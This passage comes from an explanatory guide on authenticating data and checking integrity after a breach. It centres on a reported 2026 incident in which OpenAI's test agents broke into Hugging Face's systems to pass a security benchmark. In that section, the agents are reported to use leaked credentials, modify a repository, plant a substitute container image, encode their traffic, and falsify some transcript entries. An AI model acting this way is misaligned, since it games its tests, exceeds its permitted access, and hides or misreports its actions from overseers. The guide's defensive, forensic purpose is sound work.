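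In a US federal court, a party offering evidence must first authenticate it, which means showing that it is what the party claims. This often required a witness until December 2017, when two additions to the Federal Rules of Evidence allowed a written certificate from a qualified person instead. Rule 902(14) covers data copied from a device, storage medium or file, if "a process of digital identification" authenticates the copy, which in practice usually means matching hashes. Rule 902(13) covers records that an electronic system generates, such as an access log, if the system produces an accurate result. The other side must get reasonable written notice and a chance to inspect the record and the certificate.

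An expert could therefore certify under Rule 902(14) that the corpus on the auditor's disk is an exact copy of the one in the vault. The certificate would not establish that the vault's copy dates from 1 April or that it contains no poisoned data. In its notes, the committee that drafted the rule similarly explains that a defendant can accept that a copy of a hard drive is exact and still deny having put the information there.

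Rule 902(13) requires a record to come from a system that produces an accurate result, and this condition is harder to meet after a break-in. If the intruder had administrator access to the logging server, the other side can argue that the system was no longer accurate. A second copy of the log, kept where the intruder couldn't reach it, is the best answer to that argument.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

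In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on a computer-security benchmark got into Hugging Face's production systems while looking for ways to pass the test. Developers all over the world download models and datasets from Hugging Face, so they had good reason to ask whether the agents had changed any of them.

On 16 July, three days after the company cut off the agents' access, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) gave two assurances. The company had found "no evidence of tampering" with public models, datasets or Spaces (small applications that it hosts), and its software supply chain "was verified clean". The first means that a search found nothing, so its value depends on where people searched and whether they would have recognised a change. The second is a claim that somebody checked the software and that it passed.

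Hugging Face gave no method for either check in that statement. It published many more details on 27 July in a technical timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). According to *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary by the IT company noze, the published packages and container images (files that bundle a program with everything it needs to run) matched their expected hashes, and Hugging Face reviewed its source code and found no unauthorised commits, branches or changes to automated workflows.

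This supports the claim about software fairly well, although "unaltered" would have been more accurate than "clean". The strength of that support depends on who could write to the list of expected hashes. The source review matters as much as the hashes, because a build system can produce valid records for a malicious package, as TanStack's did.

### What the agents could write to

The agents obtained write access. In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI says that on 10 July an agent found 14 users' Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset, confirmed that the accounts had write access and shared the credentials with other agents. According to noze, the agents also gained write access to Hugging Face's own source code.

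The agents used that permission at least once. OpenAI reports that on 13 July they modified a private source repository, opened a draft proposal to change the code and set off an automated job. The change never reached the main code, a release or the production systems. That modification is hard to reconcile with a review that found no unauthorised commits or branches, unless the review covered only what remained afterwards. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, a post on Dubach's personal blog, reports more narrowly that Hugging Face found no unauthorised change that *shipped*, which fits both accounts. Dubach recommends separate sentences for access, modification and publication. On these accounts, the agents gained access and modified a repository, but their change was not published.

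The published accounts describe checks for some assets and not for others:

| Asset | What the agents could do | Check described | Reported result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Packages and container images | Write to source code | Comparison with expected hashes | All matched |
| Source code | Write; they modified one private repository | Review of commits, branches and workflows | No unauthorised change shipped |
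| Internal database of the dataset service | Read | Review of network logs and of the machines examined | No writes found, no bulk copying |
| Public models and datasets | Write, through 14 users' accounts | None | "No evidence of tampering" |

The bottom row covers the assets that matter most to outside developers. Neither the disclosure of 16 July nor OpenAI's account of the intrusion and response explains how anyone checked the public datasets. The timeline summaries by noze and Dubach don't give a method either. Hugging Face may well have checked them thoroughly, but outsiders can't assess the check.

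Hugging Face keeps public datasets in Git-based repositories, so it could have run a good check by comparing the stored files with the hashes in Git's records. Users who had downloaded a dataset before the intrusion could make the same comparison, as the owners of kernel.org clones did in 2011.

But comparing files with the Git record would not expose a change made through one of the 14 accounts, because Git would have recorded it as an ordinary update by the account's owner. To rule out such changes, Hugging Face would have to list every update from those accounts during the period in question and ask the owners which ones they had made.

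The agents wrote to some public dataset repositories. OpenAI says they "repurposed" one to hold private data they had taken, but it does not say who owned the repository. If the agents had created it themselves, repurposing it did not affect the integrity of anyone else's data. If it belonged to a customer, Hugging Face's assurance needs an exception.

### The dates and the logs

Hugging Face dated the first recovered action to 9 July, and the agents' entry into its production systems to 11 July. A cautious investigator would start much earlier for user accounts whose credentials were exposed. OpenAI found that an agent had used an exposed Hugging Face credential on 13 May, and that other agents had used exposed credentials to create a repository on 26 May. OpenAI has no evidence that the 26 May activity was connected with the July intrusion, but the credentials were public, so strangers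 could have used them too. A reference copy of a dataset from one of those accounts should therefore date from before the credential leaked.

Logs can be tampered with too, since an intruder who controls a machine can edit or delete the logs on it. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), by the security writer Bruce Schneier, reproduces the timeline's summary, which puts the number of recovered actions at about 17,600. Hugging Face reconstructed these actions from the agents' logs on an outside machine the agents had taken over, and matched them with its own platform's logs. An action that appears in both sets is therefore much better established than one that appears only in the agents' logs.

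This risk was real, because some of the agents falsified records of what they had done. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, reports false entries in roughly 7% of the agent transcripts METR evaluated. All the false entries METR saw were small. The transcripts were OpenAI's records of its own tests rather than the logs that Hugging Face used, so they don't show that anything in the timeline is wrong.

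A search of a genuine log can also miss evidence it contains. The agents had encoded much of their traffic. According to noze, a simple search found only a quarter as many stolen secrets as a search run after Hugging Face decoded the traffic. An investigator who stopped after the simple search could have truthfully reported no evidence that the agents had taken the rest.

Some independent evidence about the dates comes from a threat-intelligence company that had been automatically cataloguing public repositories, including two where the agents stored material. Its sponsored article in SC Media, *Dead drops in public*, reports upload times from 17:01 UTC on 11 July to 01:38 the next morning. Neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face controlled those timestamps, but the uploads span less than nine hours of a campaign that lasted about 108 hours.

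### What the companies corrected

Several early statements changed as more evidence became available. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that its models had obtained test solutions directly from Hugging Face's production database. According to noze, the first version of the timeline described five datasets as holding solutions to the test. On 30 July, Hugging Face replaced this with a more careful statement, quoted by Schneier, that the datasets' names and files "suggest a connection" to the challenges and solutions.

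Dubach lists the other corrections. Hugging Face had confused the length of the whole campaign (four and a half days) with the time the agents spent in its own systems (two and a half days). It also clarified that the benchmark's maintainers had no part in OpenAI's test. None of the corrections he lists concerns the integrity of public models and datasets. The wording on that point became stronger between 16 and 27 July, from no evidence of tampering to a statement that no customer-facing models or datasets beyond the five "were affected". A reader would want to know what further check justified the change.

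Hugging Face hired outside forensic specialists, and OpenAI asked the security company CrowdStrike to validate its key findings. METR published the most detailed outside work, based on six days at OpenAI's offices, about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. METR studied the agents' behaviour rather than the state of Hugging Face's datasets, so its investigation, though valuable, does not prove that the datasets are unaltered. It also did not set out to confirm OpenAI's report, and it had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents that it describes as often unreliable.

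### Were the systems rebuilt from clean images?

Hugging Face said that it had "rebuilt the compromised nodes", meaning the affected servers. OpenAI reinstalled the servers it knew the agents had compromised and began rebuilding a cluster, a database and storage systems. In describing its recovery, neither company said that it rebuilt doubtful systems from clean images. To show that the images were clean, each company would have to identify them by hash and explain why the agents could not have altered them.

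An incident at OpenAI gives a good reason to ask for this. OpenAI's report confirms that the agents tampered with an internal cache by storing their own container image under the name of a trusted one. Any job that requested the trusted image by name could have received the agents' version, though OpenAI found no evidence that any did. A job that requested the image by its hash would have rejected the substitute.

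New servers are also of limited use if old keys still work. On 19 July, agents in a separate test regained administrator access to one of OpenAI's internal services with key material that earlier agents had left in a cache. A rebuild therefore has to include issuing new keys and searching caches and restored data for copies of the old ones.

OpenAI also benefited from preserving evidence before removing it. On 20 July, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files they had saved from an account the agents had used for storage. Hugging Face recognised two of them as credentials it had already replaced during its own response, which helped the companies establish that they were investigating the same incident.

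### When there is no trustworthy reference

Sometimes every surviving copy is too recent, or the intruder could have reached all of them. The developer then has four options, which can be combined.

The developer can rebuild the data from its sources. For web text, this means downloading the Common Crawl dumps again and repeating each step with reviewed code and classifiers. The computing is affordable for the example corpus, but licensed books, human ratings and deleted pages may be impossible to replace. If the rebuilt corpus matches the suspect one, the developer avoids the cost of retraining; if not, every model trained on the old corpus is still in doubt. Rebuilding can remove the intruder's changes, but it will bring back any page that was malicious at the source.

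The developer can also return to a checkpoint from before the intrusion and repeat the rest of the training. If the earliest possible tampering with Open-1B had been at step 60,000 of 80,957, the developer would have to repeat about a quarter of the run. For a large commercial model, that could cost millions of dollars. This option requires a trustworthy hash of the checkpoint and trustworthy data for the remaining steps. It also leaves in place whatever the model learned before the checkpoint. If the developer dates the tampering too late and picks a checkpoint already trained on poisoned data, a backdoor may survive the clean training that follows.

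Testing the model's behaviour is much cheaper and may take only days. It works best when investigators know what to look for. If they suspect that someone deleted the warnings about administrator passwords, they can ask the model a few hundred questions about routers and compare its answers with those of an earlier model. Testing for an unknown backdoor is much less reliable, as the searches for triggers showed. If the intruder had some skill and weeks of access, a good test result is therefore only weak evidence that the model was not tampered with.

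The last option is to withdraw the model. The developer loses the income from it and possibly the whole cost of training. Withdrawal protects future users only if the developer can find all the copies, including models fine-tuned from it or trained on its output. Nobody can recall weights that are already public. OpenAI had trouble finding every copy even within the company when it withdrew the research models behind the intrusion because of their behaviour. Staff had reported by 23 July that all work with that family of models was shut down, but on 29 July they found one more checkpoint in use.

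The right choice depends on what the model is allowed to do. Behavioural tests may be enough for a model that sorts customer emails, because a person can correct its mistakes. A model that runs commands on company servers could do serious damage with one backdoor, so its developer should retrain or withdraw it unless there is good evidence that the intruder never reached the data or the weights.

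### Public statements and the evidence they need

The table lists common statements after an incident and what a company would have to show for each:

| Statement | Evidence it requires |
| --- | --- |
| "We have no evidence of tampering." | A list of the assets and logs searched, the dates they cover, and a reason to think the search would have found a change |
| "The intruder only read data." | The permissions of every identity the intruder held, and write logs that the intruder could not edit |
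| "Nobody altered our datasets." | A hash comparison of every file with a copy from before the earliest possible access, and an explanation of each difference |
| "Our backups confirm that the data is intact." | The date of the backup, an outside timestamp or root for it, and a list of everyone who could write to it |
| "Our software supply chain was verified clean." | Matching hashes from a list outside the intruder's reach, a review of source and workflow changes, and ideally an independent rebuild |
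| "We rebuilt affected systems from clean images." | The hash and origin of each image, and confirmation that all the old keys have stopped working |
| "The model is unaffected." | Weights that match a hash from before the intrusion, or a trustworthy record of every batch and training step since then |
| "Outside experts confirmed our findings." | The experts' names, the questions they examined, the data they saw and who selected it |
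| "Our training data is clean." | Evidence about the sources and the documents themselves, since no hash comparison can establish this; for a billion web pages, nobody can currently provide enough |
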